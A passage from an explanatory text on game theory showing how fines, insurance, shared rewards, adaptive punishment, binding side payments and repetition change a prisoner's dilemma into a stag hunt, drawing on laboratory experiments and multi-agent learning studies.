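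Groups that voted for the fine contained more people who wanted it, but this explains only a small part of the difference. Among players who had personally voted for the fine, first-round cooperation was 58% when the computer imposed it and 82% when the group chose it. In groups that kept the original payoffs, cooperation was 15% after a random decision and 18% after a vote, so how the decision was made mattered little. This fits the difference between the games, because a vote can change what players expect of each other, but those expectations affect which choice is better only in the stag hunt. Even 72% is well below the threshold of 94%, though, so many players cooperated when their own payoffs probably favoured defecting.

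*Expressive Law* reports a similar contrast with a much weaker incentive. The experimenters told players that one of the two actions would bring a penalty 10% of the time. The penalty was too small to change the equilibria, but announcing it moved groups from one equilibrium to another in a coordination game, while having no effect on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

Insurance for the lone cooperator has the opposite effect to a fine for exploitation, because it raises S, which reduces fear but leaves greed at 1. The running example remains a prisoner's dilemma up to a payment of 3 and becomes chicken beyond that. With a payment of 4, for example, a lone cooperator gets 4, which is more than the 3 from mutual defection. No amount of insurance produces a stag hunt, because a player still gets 6 instead of 5 by defecting on a cooperator.

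*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) compared the two approaches in experiments where people could contribute money to a joint effort that might fail. One version offered a money-back guarantee, which removed fear by returning contributions if the effort failed. Another enforced a "fair share", which removed greed by making everyone contribute if the effort succeeded. In three replications, the guarantee did no better than the ordinary dilemma, while the fair-share rule raised contributions significantly. Dawes and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a guarantee undermines itself because people who expect it to work also expect others to contribute, and can then gain by keeping their own money. Participants' stated expectations of others gave this explanation some support but did not fully account for the results.

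Insurance is much more useful when the game is already a stag hunt, because fear is then the only reason to defect. With T = 4, a payment of 2 to a lone cooperator lowers the threshold from 3/4 to 1/2, and a payment above 3 makes cooperation dominant. If both players respond by cooperating, the outside party never has to pay. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) analyse promises of this kind by a party who can offer payments but can't fine anyone or forbid any action. In the running example, however, such a party must pay each player more than 1 in every round in which both cooperate, since otherwise each would gain by defecting.

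### When the incentive can stop

The distinction between the two games matters most when the outside party wants to withdraw. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planning agent to reward and punish two policy gradient learners. The planner estimated how its incentives would change the learners' next update, and adjusted them to increase the learners' combined payoff. The learners initially cooperated 25% of the time. They played three games, all with R = 3 and P = 1: the prisoner's dilemma (T = 4, S = 0), chicken (T = 3.5, S = 2) and the stag hunt (T = 2, S = 0). The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

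| Game | No planner | After 4,000 episodes with the planner | After 4,000 more without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Without the planner, the stag hunt went as badly as the prisoner's dilemma, because the learners started at 25% cooperation, below the 50% threshold. Once the planner had moved them past it, they no longer needed its help. The figure for chicken is harder to interpret. Mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium there, and the runs varied widely, so some pairs may not have finished learning to defect.

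In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner at first rewarded cooperation, which pushed both greed and fear below zero. Once the learners were cooperating, it relied on punishing defection instead, and the amount it handed out fell towards zero as defection became rare. But the threat of punishment had to remain, since cooperation collapsed when Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off.

The planner was less reliable in the stag hunt when it could only move payoffs from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation averaged 69%, and the results varied so much that about seven of the ten runs probably succeeded while the others failed. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution is poorly suited to this game because it can't make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less attractive.

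Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the outside party can withdraw part of the incentive. In the running example, a bonus of 3.5 makes cooperation dominant. Once nearly everyone cooperates, the bonus can drop to 1.5, because the share of cooperators is then well above the threshold of 0.75. Below 1, defection becomes dominant again.

Later work on "steering" looks for incentives that guide learners to a chosen equilibrium at a reasonable cost. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) uses a stag hunt with R = 5, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 0, where the threshold is 2/3. Extra rewards led policy gradient learners to mutual cooperation from starting points where they would otherwise have learned to defect. The method starts with a list of candidate learning rules and chooses each reward based on how the learners have responded so far, so the outside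 party doesn't need to know the learning rule in advance.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) studies learners known only to do about as well on average, in the long run, as the best single action would have done. It proves that no fixed total budget is guaranteed to steer them, even in a two-player coordination game, though the average payment per round can still shrink to zero. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, show how an outside party can steer players with average payments that shrink to zero, even without knowing the players' payoffs and seeing only the outcome of each round. Their tests include a stag hunt. Their bound on the average payment falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T here is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 256 times as many rounds.

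### A fixed reward for cooperators to share

A bonus for each cooperator becomes more expensive as cooperation spreads. Cuesta, Jiménez and colleagues (2007), in *The Shared Reward Dilemma*, studied a scheme with a capped cost, in which cooperators split a fixed reward ρ. With two players, a lone cooperator receives S + ρ, and each of two cooperators receives R + ρ/2. The reward therefore reduces fear by ρ but greed by only ρ/2. The game is a stag hunt when

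2(T − R) < ρ < P − S

Such a reward exists only if greed is less than half of fear. If greed is more than half of fear, the game passes through chicken on its way to harmony, and if it is exactly half, the game goes to harmony directly. In the running example the ratio is 1/3, so a reward between 2 and 3 produces a stag hunt. The threshold is

p* = (3 − ρ)/(2 − ρ/2)

which is 2/3 at ρ = 2.5 and 1/3 at ρ = 2.8. It reaches 1/2 at about ρ = 2.67. Under mutual cooperation, a shared reward of that size costs 2.67 a round, while the individual bonuses that give the same threshold cost 4.

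A larger reward for cooperating lowers p*, which makes mutual cooperation easier for learners to reach. It also lowers the rate of cooperation in the mixed equilibrium, because the partner must be less likely to cooperate for a player to remain indifferent. This lower rate doesn't mean that the reward discourages cooperation, since the equilibrium is unstable and learners don't stay there.

Larger groups behave differently. Cuesta and colleagues let each of n players play the prisoner's dilemma with all the others, while all the cooperators in the group split ρ. The first player to cooperate among defectors gets the whole reward and gives up P − S against each of the others, so full defection is stable only if ρ is below (n − 1)(P − S). When everyone cooperates, each player gets only ρ/n, so full cooperation is stable only if ρ is above n(n − 1)(T − R). Both can be stable at once only if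 the ratio of greed to fear is below 1/n. The running example's ratio of 1/3 is low enough for pairs, but not for groups of three or more. Applying the model to groups of four gives these outcomes:

| Shared reward ρ | Outcome under replicator dynamics |
|---|---|
| Below 9 | Everyone defects |
| 9 to 12 | A stable mix, rising from no cooperators to 38% |
| 12 to about 13.6 | Either full cooperation or a stable mix, rising from 38% to 73% cooperators |
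| Above about 13.6 | Everyone cooperates |

If the reward rises gradually from zero, cooperation climbs to 73% and then jumps to 100%. If the reward then falls, full cooperation lasts until ρ drops below 12, and then the share of cooperators falls back to 38%. Establishing full cooperation therefore takes a larger reward than maintaining it, as with the individual bonus. But the alternative to full cooperation is now often a mixed population rather than universal defection.

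### Punishment that responds to behaviour

In practice, authorities often tighten enforcement when violations spread and relax it when they become rare. Ke, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas*, modelled a population in which this happens while the players are learning. They set R = 1 and P = 0. The strength of punishment, β, runs from 0 to 1. A player who exploits a cooperator loses βT, and the exploited cooperator gains ηβT. The number η measures how well enforcement targets defectors and compensates cooperators. The share of cooperators, x, follows replicator dynamics, while punishment changes according to

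dβ/dt = β(1 − β)(1 − x − θx)

With θ = 1, the value used in the paper's examples, punishment grows when fewer than half of the players cooperate and weakens when more than half do.

One set of examples starts from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 2 and S = −0.6, where greed is 1 and fear is 0.6. Punishment removes greed once β exceeds 0.5 and fear once β exceeds 0.3/η, so η determines which games the population passes through.

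| η | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Full defection under maximum punishment is stable |
| 0.4 | The population cycles through the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and harmony |
| 0.6 | It circles between the prisoner's dilemma and harmony |
| 0.8 | It settles in chicken, with half of the players cooperating |

With η = 0.4, widespread defection causes punishment to grow. The game becomes a stag hunt at β = 0.5 and a harmony game at β = 0.75, and cooperation spreads. Punishment then weakens, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again, and defection returns. *Proactive Incentive Regulation in Multi-Agent Systems with Environmental Feedback* (2026), which combines punishment with changes in the players' environment, also finds cycles. In some of them, the swings grow until the system approaches its four extreme states in turn.

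With η = 0.2, some fear remains even at maximum punishment, so the game is still a stag hunt. The threshold there is only 1/6, but once the share of cooperators drops below that, no level of punishment in the model can raise it again.

The running example, which has T = 1.5 and S = −1.5 in Ke and colleagues' units, does no better. Maximum punishment leaves fear at 1.5(1 − η), which is positive for any η below 1, so full defection is always stable. Full cooperation is never stable, because punishment fades when most players cooperate, and greed then returns. Baumann and colleagues' planner avoided this problem because its threat remained even as its spending fell.

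Letting punishment fade does no harm if the original game is a stag hunt. Ke and colleagues also started with T = 0.9 and S = −0.6, where the threshold without punishment is about 0.86. With η = 0.2, full cooperation and full defection were both stable. With η = 0.8, the population reached full cooperation and stayed there after punishment had faded to nothing.

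## Payments that players promise each other

A bonus or a fine needs an outside party with money to spend or the authority to punish, but the players can also pay each other. In 1994, the economist Hal Varian proposed the compensation mechanism, which adds a stage before the prisoner's dilemma. In this first stage, both players simultaneously make binding offers to pay the other a certain amount for cooperating. In the second stage, they see both offers and then choose whether to cooperate. A player who cooperates collects the partner's offer, whatever the partner does.

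Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, connect the mechanism with an example from the economist Ronald Coase. A rancher's cattle damage a farmer's crops, and the farmer loses more than the rancher gains. Even if the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer can pay the rancher to restrain them, and both end up better off. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player is in both the rancher's and the farmer's position, because each can harm the other by defecting and can pay the other not to.

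### How an offer changes the game

Let H₁ be player 1's offer to player 2, and H₂ player 2's offer to player 1. In a symmetric game, player 1's payoffs become:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | R − H₁ + H₂ | S + H₂ |
| **Player 1 defects** | T − H₁ | P |

A player's own offer affects how much that player earns, but not which action earns more. Player 1 pays H₁ whenever player 2 cooperates, so H₁ appears in both rows of the first column and cancels when player 1 compares the two actions. Player 1's greed becomes T − R − H₂ and fear becomes P − S − H₂, exactly as if an outside party had offered player 1 a bonus of H₂ for cooperating.

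In the running example, offers of 2 from each player give T = 4, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 2. The threshold is 1/2, as it was with an outside bonus of 2. That bonus cost the outside party 4 in every round of mutual cooperation. Here the players' payments to each other cancel out when both cooperate, and no outside money enters the game in any outcome. When only one player cooperates, the two still earn 6 between them, but the exploiter now gets 4 instead of 6 and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0.

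### How much to offer

Game theorists usually analyse a game with stages by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a pair of plans in which neither player can gain by changing only their own plan, either at the start or after any pair of offers. Qin (2005), in *Penalties and Rewards As Inducements To Cooperate*, worked out which offers can lead to mutual cooperation in such an equilibrium. In the running example, these are the offers from 1 to 3, including both endpoints. An outside bonus produces a stag hunt over the same range, but without the endpoints.

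If an offer is below 1, the recipient still has a reason to exploit a cooperator. An offer above 3 makes cooperation dominant for the recipient, but the player making it pays more than necessary. If both offer 5, either can cut the offer to 4 and save 1 without changing what anyone does.

Charness and colleagues explain why players might not reduce their offers within the range, say from 2 to 1.5. The game that follows the offers is a stag hunt, so mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and a partner who expected 2 can credibly threaten to defect after a lower offer. The threat works only because of this second equilibrium, and it allows a whole range of offers to be stable.

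In some dilemmas, no offers work. If a player must pay more than R − S for the partner's cooperation, that player would rather keep the money and let the partner defect. The payments can also be so unequal that one player would prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

Qin also analysed promises to pay a penalty for defecting on a cooperator. If both penalties are 2, the payoffs are the same as with two offers of 2. But in the running example, equilibrium penalties can range from 1, which is what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, to 5, which is what the cooperator loses. Players who both cooperate never pay the penalties, so they save nothing by reducing them. Penalties above 3 can therefore be part of an equilibrium even though they make cooperation dominant, while offers above 3 cannot.

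### Three dilemmas in the laboratory

Charness and colleagues tested the mechanism in nine sessions of 16 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used three prisoner's dilemmas, running two sessions of each with offers and one without. Each session lasted 25 periods, and in each period players had a new random partner from their group of four. Players learned their role for the period, made whole-number offers, saw both offers and then chose their moves. Payoffs were in cents, and people earned about $15 on average, including $5 for turning up.

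All three games were asymmetric, so each player had their own greed, fear and threshold. The table shows Game 1 before any offers and after player 1 offers 12 and player 2 offers 16. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | No offers: player 2 cooperates | No offers: player 2 defects | Offers of 12 and 16: player 2 cooperates | Offers of 12 and 16: player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
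| **Player 1 cooperates** | 40, 52 | 8, 60 | 44, 48 | 24, 44 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 52, 8 | 28, 24 | 40, 20 | 28, 24 |

Before the offers, player 1 has greed of 12 and fear of 20, and player 2 has greed of 8 and fear of 16. Player 1 then receives an offer of 16 and player 2 receives an offer of 12, which leaves both with greed of −4 and fear of 4. Both players therefore have a threshold of 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2.

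Offers raised the share of cooperative choices considerably in every game:

| Game | Cooperation without offers | Cooperation with offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The cooperation figures for games with offers include pairs who offered too little to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. About 68% of all pairs of offers made it an equilibrium of the game that followed, and just over half were consistent with mutual cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the 32% that did not make it an equilibrium, at least one player still gained by defecting against a cooperator, and cooperation was much lower.

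Once the offers were large enough, there was little sign that people gradually learned either to cooperate or to defect. When Charness and colleagues added the period number to their statistical model, its effect was mostly insignificant.

### Which offers worked best

When mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, each extra cent a player was promised for cooperating raised the probability of cooperating by about 3 to 4 percentage points. The amount the player had promised to pay the partner made no significant difference. This is consistent with the payoffs, since only the offer a player receives changes that player's greed and fear. Because the offers came from randomly assigned partners, the result is also fairly good evidence that larger offers cause more cooperation.

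A borderline offer, which exactly equals the recipient's greed, led to much less cooperation than a slightly larger one. If player 2 offers only 12 in Game 1, player 1 earns 40 against a cooperator either way, but cooperating is still worse against a defector. The threshold is then 1, so any doubt about the partner is a reason to defect. Charness and colleagues suggest that resentment may also matter, because player 1's cooperation would be worth 32 to player 2 but bring player 1 no net gain. Cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher after borderline offers than after insufficient ones, and a further 18 to 38 points higher when both offers were above the border. For pairs whose offers were consistent with subgame-perfect cooperation, borderline offers lowered the chance that both players cooperated by about 32 points.

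The rate of mutual cooperation also depended on how the two offers compared. Equal offers leave the payoffs from mutual cooperation unchanged, while unequal offers narrow or widen the gap between the two players' payoffs. The next table gives the rate of mutual cooperation for offers consistent with subgame-perfect cooperation.

| Game | Offers widened the gap | Offers were equal | Offers narrowed the gap |
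|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 77% | 52% |
| 2 | 47% | 67% | 61% |
| 3 | 23% | 35% | 32% |

Equal offers did best in all three games, although some of these results come from only about 20 pairs. Other things equal, they raised mutual cooperation by about 21 points over offers that widened the gap. A dislike of inequality can't explain this, because offers that narrowed the gap should then have done better still. Players also didn't seem willing to give up money for equality, since narrowing the gap made a player significantly more likely to cooperate only when that player gained from it.

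Charness and colleagues think that equal offers may show that both players recognise the problem, or may simply lead each to think the other is more likely to cooperate. In a stag hunt, that belief is enough to change which choice is better. But players chose their own offers, so pairs who made equal ones may already have been more inclined to cooperate.

The strongest example comes from Game 2, where both players in 27 pairs offered exactly 9, the smallest equal offer above the border. This left each player with a threshold of 7/8, so cooperating made sense only for a player who was almost certain that the partner would cooperate too. Most players acted as if they were that certain, and both cooperated in 23 of the 27 pairs (85%).

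### Do thresholds explain the differences between games?

Charness and colleagues did not calculate cooperation thresholds, but these follow from the payoffs. If a player receives an offer of H, the threshold is

p* = (fear − H) / (fear − greed)

where greed and fear are the values before the offer, and H lies between them. The table applies this formula to an offer of 12 to each player and compares the results with the rates of mutual cooperation after offers consistent with subgame-perfect cooperation.

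| Game | Player 1: greed, fear | Player 2: greed, fear | p* at an offer of 12: player 1, player 2 | Observed mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 20 | 8, 16 | 1, 1/2 | 54% |
| 2 | 8, 16 | 8, 16 | 1/2, 1/2 | 60% |
| 3 | 8, 24 | 8, 28 | 3/4, 4/5 | 29% |

The thresholds correctly predict more cooperation in Game 2 than in Game 3, but they don't explain the rate in Game 1. With an offer of 12 in Game 1, player 1 should cooperate only if certain that player 2 will too, yet the observed cooperation rate is close to that of Game 2. Using 12 understates the incentive for many players, because it is the least that player 1 could receive in a subgame-perfect equilibrium with mutual cooperation, and many received more.

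A better comparison is the total that the two players must offer to bring both thresholds down to 1/2. This total is 24 in Game 2, 28 in Game 1 and 34 in Game 3, which matches the order of the cooperation rates. The two players' combined offers behind those rates averaged 24 across the three games, so they would typically have left players in Game 3 with high thresholds.

Three games are too few to establish that thresholds caused the differences, and other features of the payoffs could also have produced them. Mutual cooperation earns the two players 40 more than mutual defection in Games 1 and 2, but only 20 more in Game 3. This gain isn't part of the formula for p*, but it may still influence people. Game 2 is also the only one in which both players have the same greed and fear, which could have made it easier for people who kept switching roles to find suitable offers.

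### Ruling out defection by looking ahead

After the offers of 12 and 16 in Game 1, mutual defection is an equilibrium of the second stage, but the theory rules it out once players consider the other offers they could have made.

If both players defect after those offers, player 2 earns 24. If player 2 offers 21 instead of 16, the offer exceeds both player 1's fear and player 1's greed, so cooperation becomes dominant for player 1. Player 2 can then cooperate too and earn 52 − 21 + 12 = 43. A player 2 who expected mutual defection would therefore not have offered 16, so player 1 can take that offer as a sign that player 2 expects cooperation.

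The same argument works for every pair of offers in the equilibrium range of Games 1 and 2. In Game 3, a player must pay more to ensure that the partner cooperates, and the argument works only if at least one offer is above 16. More than three-quarters of the pairs in the equilibrium range had no offer that high.

At least one player defected in 46% of the pairs in Game 1 whose offers were in the equilibrium range, and in 40% of those in Game 2, although the theory predicts mutual cooperation in all of them. Charness and colleagues had expected few people to follow such reasoning, which depends on an offer that nobody made. It may still have had some influence, since cooperation was lowest in Game 3, where the reasoning usually fails, but that game differs from the others in too many ways to tell.

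In the running example, the argument works when both players offer 2. A player who expected mutual defection could instead offer 3.1, secure the partner's cooperation and earn 5 − 3.1 + 2 = 3.9, which is more than the 3 from mutual defection. The argument fails when neither player offers anything, because a player who alone offered 3.1 would earn at most 6 − 3.1 = 2.9, by defecting while the partner cooperated. Making no offers and then defecting is therefore also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so players can fail to coordinate in the first stage as well as the second.

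### When sufficient offers make cooperation dominant

James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first experimental test of the mechanism in a prisoner's dilemma in 1999. Player 1's payoffs were T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and player 2's were T = 11, R = 7, P = 4 and S = 0. Greed and fear are both 3 for player 1 and both 4 for player 2, so, as in the donation game, no offers produce a stag hunt.

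If player 1 offers 4 and player 2 offers 3, each player earns the same from either action, so every combination of choices is an equilibrium. If each offers one unit more, cooperation is dominant for both, so neither needs to form a belief about what the other will do.

*Approval Mechanism to Solve Prisoner's Dilemma* (Saijo, Masuda and Yamakawa, 2018) describes the experiment, in which participants played the ordinary game for 15 periods with random partners and then played with offers for another 25. Cooperation was 26% in the ordinary game and 50.5% with offers. About a third of participants still had difficulty reaching the equilibrium after 20 periods with offers.

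Players cooperated 43% to 68% of the time in Charness and colleagues' stag hunts, where cooperation depends on trust, and 50.5% of the time in Andreoni and Varian's game, where it is dominant. The increase over the ordinary game was proportionally larger in the stag hunts. This doesn't show that cooperation is as easy to achieve in stag hunts as in games where it is dominant. Andreoni and Varian's participants had already played 15 periods without offers, whereas Charness and colleagues used separate groups for play with and without offers. The participants also came from different populations.

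The required offers also differed in size relative to what the players would earn together by defecting. To make cooperation strictly better than defection against a cooperator, the two offers in Andreoni and Varian's game had to total 9, more than the 7 from mutual defection. In Game 1 they had to total 22, compared with 52 from mutual defection. In both experiments, the overall cooperation rate does not distinguish people who offered too little from people who defected despite a sufficient offer.

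Saijo and colleagues tested the mechanism again at Osaka University, using a symmetric game with T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7. Greed and fear are both 3, so sufficient offers again turn the game directly into one where cooperation is dominant. Nobody met the same partner twice in 19 periods. Cooperation was 7.9% without offers. With offers, it was 63.3% in the first period and 75.2% overall. The overall rate is higher than in any of the three asymmetric games, but about a quarter of choices were still defections, while theory predicts none.

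Saijo and colleagues compared the compensation mechanism with an approval mechanism, in which players see each other's choices and can then reject them. If either player does, both receive the payoff from mutual defection. In the running example, a lone cooperator who rejects the outcome turns both T and S into 3. Greed is then −2 and fear is 0, so a cooperator risks nothing. Cooperation averaged 93.2% under the approval mechanism. Saijo and colleagues think it did better partly because players had only four second stages to think through, while the compensation mechanism has a different one for every pair of offers.

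*Choice overload, coordination and inequality* (Midler, Figuières and Willinger, 2013) also supports the idea that too many options are a problem. It tested 232 participants on a variant in which one player harms the other and both name a price for stopping the harm. The mechanism did worse when players had more prices to choose from, but not when equilibria were added without adding options. Unequal payoffs also affected the results, though not always for the worse, because a more unequal equilibrium could make the others more appealing.

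The mechanism has had mixed results across applications. Hamaguchi, Mitani and Saijo (2003, *Does the Varian Mechanism Work?*) found that it did not work as theory predicts in an emissions-trading experiment, and that behaviour depended heavily on the size of the penalties.

### Binding offers and their side effects

All these results depend on enforcement. If players could break their promises, a player whose partner had cooperated would gain by not paying, so the offers would do little to encourage cooperation. Qin suggests that each player could deposit the money with a neutral third party, as builders and house buyers often do. The players therefore still need an outside party, but it only has to hold the money and observe who cooperated. It doesn't need to know the payoffs or spend its own money.

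Players need to know each other's payoffs reasonably well, since the right offer depends on the partner's greed and fear. Charness and colleagues' participants may have been unusually good at such calculations. The researchers sent an email to recruit students with high grades or a major in mathematics or science, and typically selected graduate students or students with grade averages above 3.70 out of 4. Without offers, these participants cooperated about as often as those in other experiments, but that is little evidence of how well other people would choose offers.

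Payment can also displace generosity. In *Contracting in the trust game*, Bracht (2010) studied a game in which an investor who does nothing keeps 2. If the investor invests, the other player, the allocator, either splits the proceeds of 8 equally or keeps them all. Some allocators could first make a binding offer to pay the investor for investing. When offers could go up to 3, investment rose to about 80% in the final rounds. When the maximum was 2, just matching what the investor could keep by not investing, investment stayed at around half for most of the experiment. Without offers, it was about a third.

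At the same time, allocators became less willing to share, splitting the proceeds about 40% of the time when no offers were possible but only about 10% when they could offer 2 or more. The payments made investing safer but also replaced some of the sharing that would have happened without them.

Promised payments can also promote cooperation that harms other people. Two firms that limit their output to keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and competition depends on their failing to do so. Charness and colleagues conclude that the law should take care to prohibit such side contracts, since enforceable promises could help firms collude just as they helped the study's participants cooperate.

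## Playing again: how a repeated prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt

Promised payments work only if someone enforces them. Players who expect to meet again can enforce cooperation themselves by withholding it from a partner who has defected. Repetition can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without changing the payoffs of any single round.

The idea is much older than game theory. In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes answers a character called the Foole, who thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement. Hobbes replies that people who have joined together for peace and defence would accept such a person only by mistake. David Hume similarly argues that I can help you without feeling any real kindness, because I expect you to return the favour to keep the exchange going. Skyrms treats both arguments as claims about a repeated game. The Foole's reasoning is correct for a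 prisoner's dilemma played once, but he is playing a repeated one.

### Trigger against always defect

Suppose that after each round, the same two players play another with probability w. The game then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Skyrms allows each player only two strategies. One is to defect in every round. The other, called trigger or Grim, is to cooperate until the partner defects and then defect in every later round.

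Two trigger players cooperate throughout. If a trigger player meets one who always defects, the defector gets T and the trigger player gets S in the first round, and both get P in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so a player's expected totals are:

| | Partner plays trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | R/(1 − w) | S + wP/(1 − w) |
| **Always defect** | T + wP/(1 − w) | P/(1 − w) |

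Skyrms's example has T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and w = 0.6. Trigger earns 7.5 against trigger and 4 against always defect, while always defect earns 7 and 5. The best reply to each strategy is the same strategy, so the choice between them is a stag hunt. The threshold is

p* = (5 − 4) / ((5 − 4) + (7.5 − 7)) = 2/3

Hobbes's argument therefore won't persuade a Foole who expects to meet other Fooles. Skyrms argues that repetition turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without solving the problem of cooperation.

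Subtracting the entries in the table gives greed and fear for the repeated game:

Greed = (T − R) − w(R − P)/(1 − w)

Fear = P − S

A player who defects on a trigger player gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later round, so greed shrinks as the number of later rounds grows. Fear is the same for every w because a trigger player who meets a defector loses P − S in the first round and nothing afterwards, when both defect. Like the fine for exploiting a cooperator, repetition reduces greed and leaves fear unchanged, so it can produce a stag hunt but never a harmony game. Fudenberg and Karreskog (2022) point out in *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models* that repetition can add equilibria but can't remove those of the single game.

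The players also need some memory. The policy gradient learners described earlier played many rounds, but each cooperated with a single probability that couldn't depend on its partner's past moves, so neither could punish a defection.

### How likely another round must be

Trigger is an equilibrium once greed is no longer positive. Setting greed to zero and solving for w gives the first threshold:

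w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

Trigger is risk dominant when p* is below 1/2. This requires greed to be below −(P − S), which gives the second threshold:

w > (T + P − S − R)/(T − S)

In the running example, the two thresholds are 1/3 and 2/3.

| Probability of another round, w | Average number of rounds | Greed | Fear | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | none; defection is dominant |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
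| 1/2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 2/3 | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −17 | 3 | 0.15 |

At w = 1/2, greed and fear are the same as in the T = 4 stag hunt. Tossing a coin after each round to decide whether to continue therefore has the same effect on the threshold as lowering the temptation from 6 to 4. When w is at least 1/3, the threshold p* in this example is 1.5 divided by the average number of rounds. Doubling that number halves the threshold, but no finite number of rounds brings it to zero.

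Unlike in a single stag hunt, p* also depends on R − P, because a defector gives up that amount in each later round.

The payoff for cooperating alone, S, appears only in the second threshold. If S fell from 0 to −6 in the running example, trigger would still be an equilibrium for w ≥ 1/3, but it would be risk dominant only for w > 5/6. Spagnolo and Blonski point out in *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* that the usual models of collusion ignore what players get when a partner cheats them. They show that every cooperative equilibrium is risk dominated for a substantial range of payoffs and discount factors.

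### Six versions in the laboratory

*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) tested both thresholds with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games, each with a new random partner. After every round, a computer drew a random number to decide whether the game continued. The payoffs T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12 were fixed, while R was 32, 40 or 48 and w was 1/2 or 3/4. Each student saw only one of the six combinations of R and w.

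The table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round of a game, before they knew anything about their partner's behaviour in it.

| R | w | Threshold p* | First game | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | none; trigger is not an equilibrium | 34% | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.81 | 34% | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 54% | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 57% | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.27 | 37% | 61% |
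| 48 | 3/4 | 0.16 | 57% | 85% |

The thresholds do little to predict cooperation in the first game, in which students cooperated almost as often in the first row as in the fifth. The differences between groups grew with experience. Between the first ten rounds of a session and rounds 111 to 120, first-round cooperation fell from 29% to 6% where trigger was not an equilibrium, fell from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was both.

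Among the simple belief learners described earlier, cooperation would rise in groups that started above p* and fall in groups that started below it. The students' average cooperation moved that way in four of the five stag hunts. The exception was the game with R = 48 and w = 1/2, where 57% cooperated at first, above the p* of 38%, but the average over all games was only 39%. Cooperation was also lower in the last game than in the first in three of the nine individual sessions where trigger was risk dominant.

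Dal Bó and Fréchette then fitted a belief-learning model to each student's choices. The model allowed for random choices that became rarer with experience, and their simulations included the students who had always made the same first move. These additions were enough to reproduce the exception. Cooperation stayed at around 40% even over 1,000 simulated games. Where trigger was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, no simulated session reached full cooperation.

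### Evidence from fifteen papers

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers with 2,415 participants. The next table shows first-round cooperation on either side of each threshold. The last column covers fewer people because many experiments stopped before the fifteenth game.

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
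|---|---|---|---|
| w below the equilibrium threshold | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| w above the equilibrium threshold | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| w below the risk threshold | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| w above the risk threshold | 54% | 56% | 63% |

Crossing the risk threshold doesn't guarantee high cooperation. Two of the pooled treatments had w = 7/8 and payoffs that made trigger risk dominant. By the seventh game, 86% of players cooperated in the treatment with a p* of about 0.05, but only about a third did in the treatment with a p* of about 0.35. By the fifteenth game, a reduction of 0.1 in p* was associated with about 11 percentage points more cooperation where trigger was risk dominant, but p* had no clear effect where it wasn't.

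The pooled data also explain why early experiments found so little benefit from repetition. Their participants played only one repeated game with each set of payoffs and each value of w. For the payoffs in one such experiment from 1978, the survey's estimates imply that raising w from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases cooperation by 13 points in the first game and by 61 points in the fifteenth. With the payoffs of the running example, the same equations predict these rates:

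| w | Threshold p* | Predicted cooperation, first game | Predicted cooperation, fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 50% | 36% |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 53% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 57% | 70% |

These equations treat w as having a smooth effect, with no jump at either threshold, so they are only a rough guide.

Players were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, as belief learning would suggest. They were also about 6 points more likely to cooperate after a game of fifteen rounds than after one of five. This second effect is harder to explain, since players knew w and the length of one game doesn't predict the length of the next. When participants in an earlier experiment were asked how long they expected games to last, most gave the exact average.

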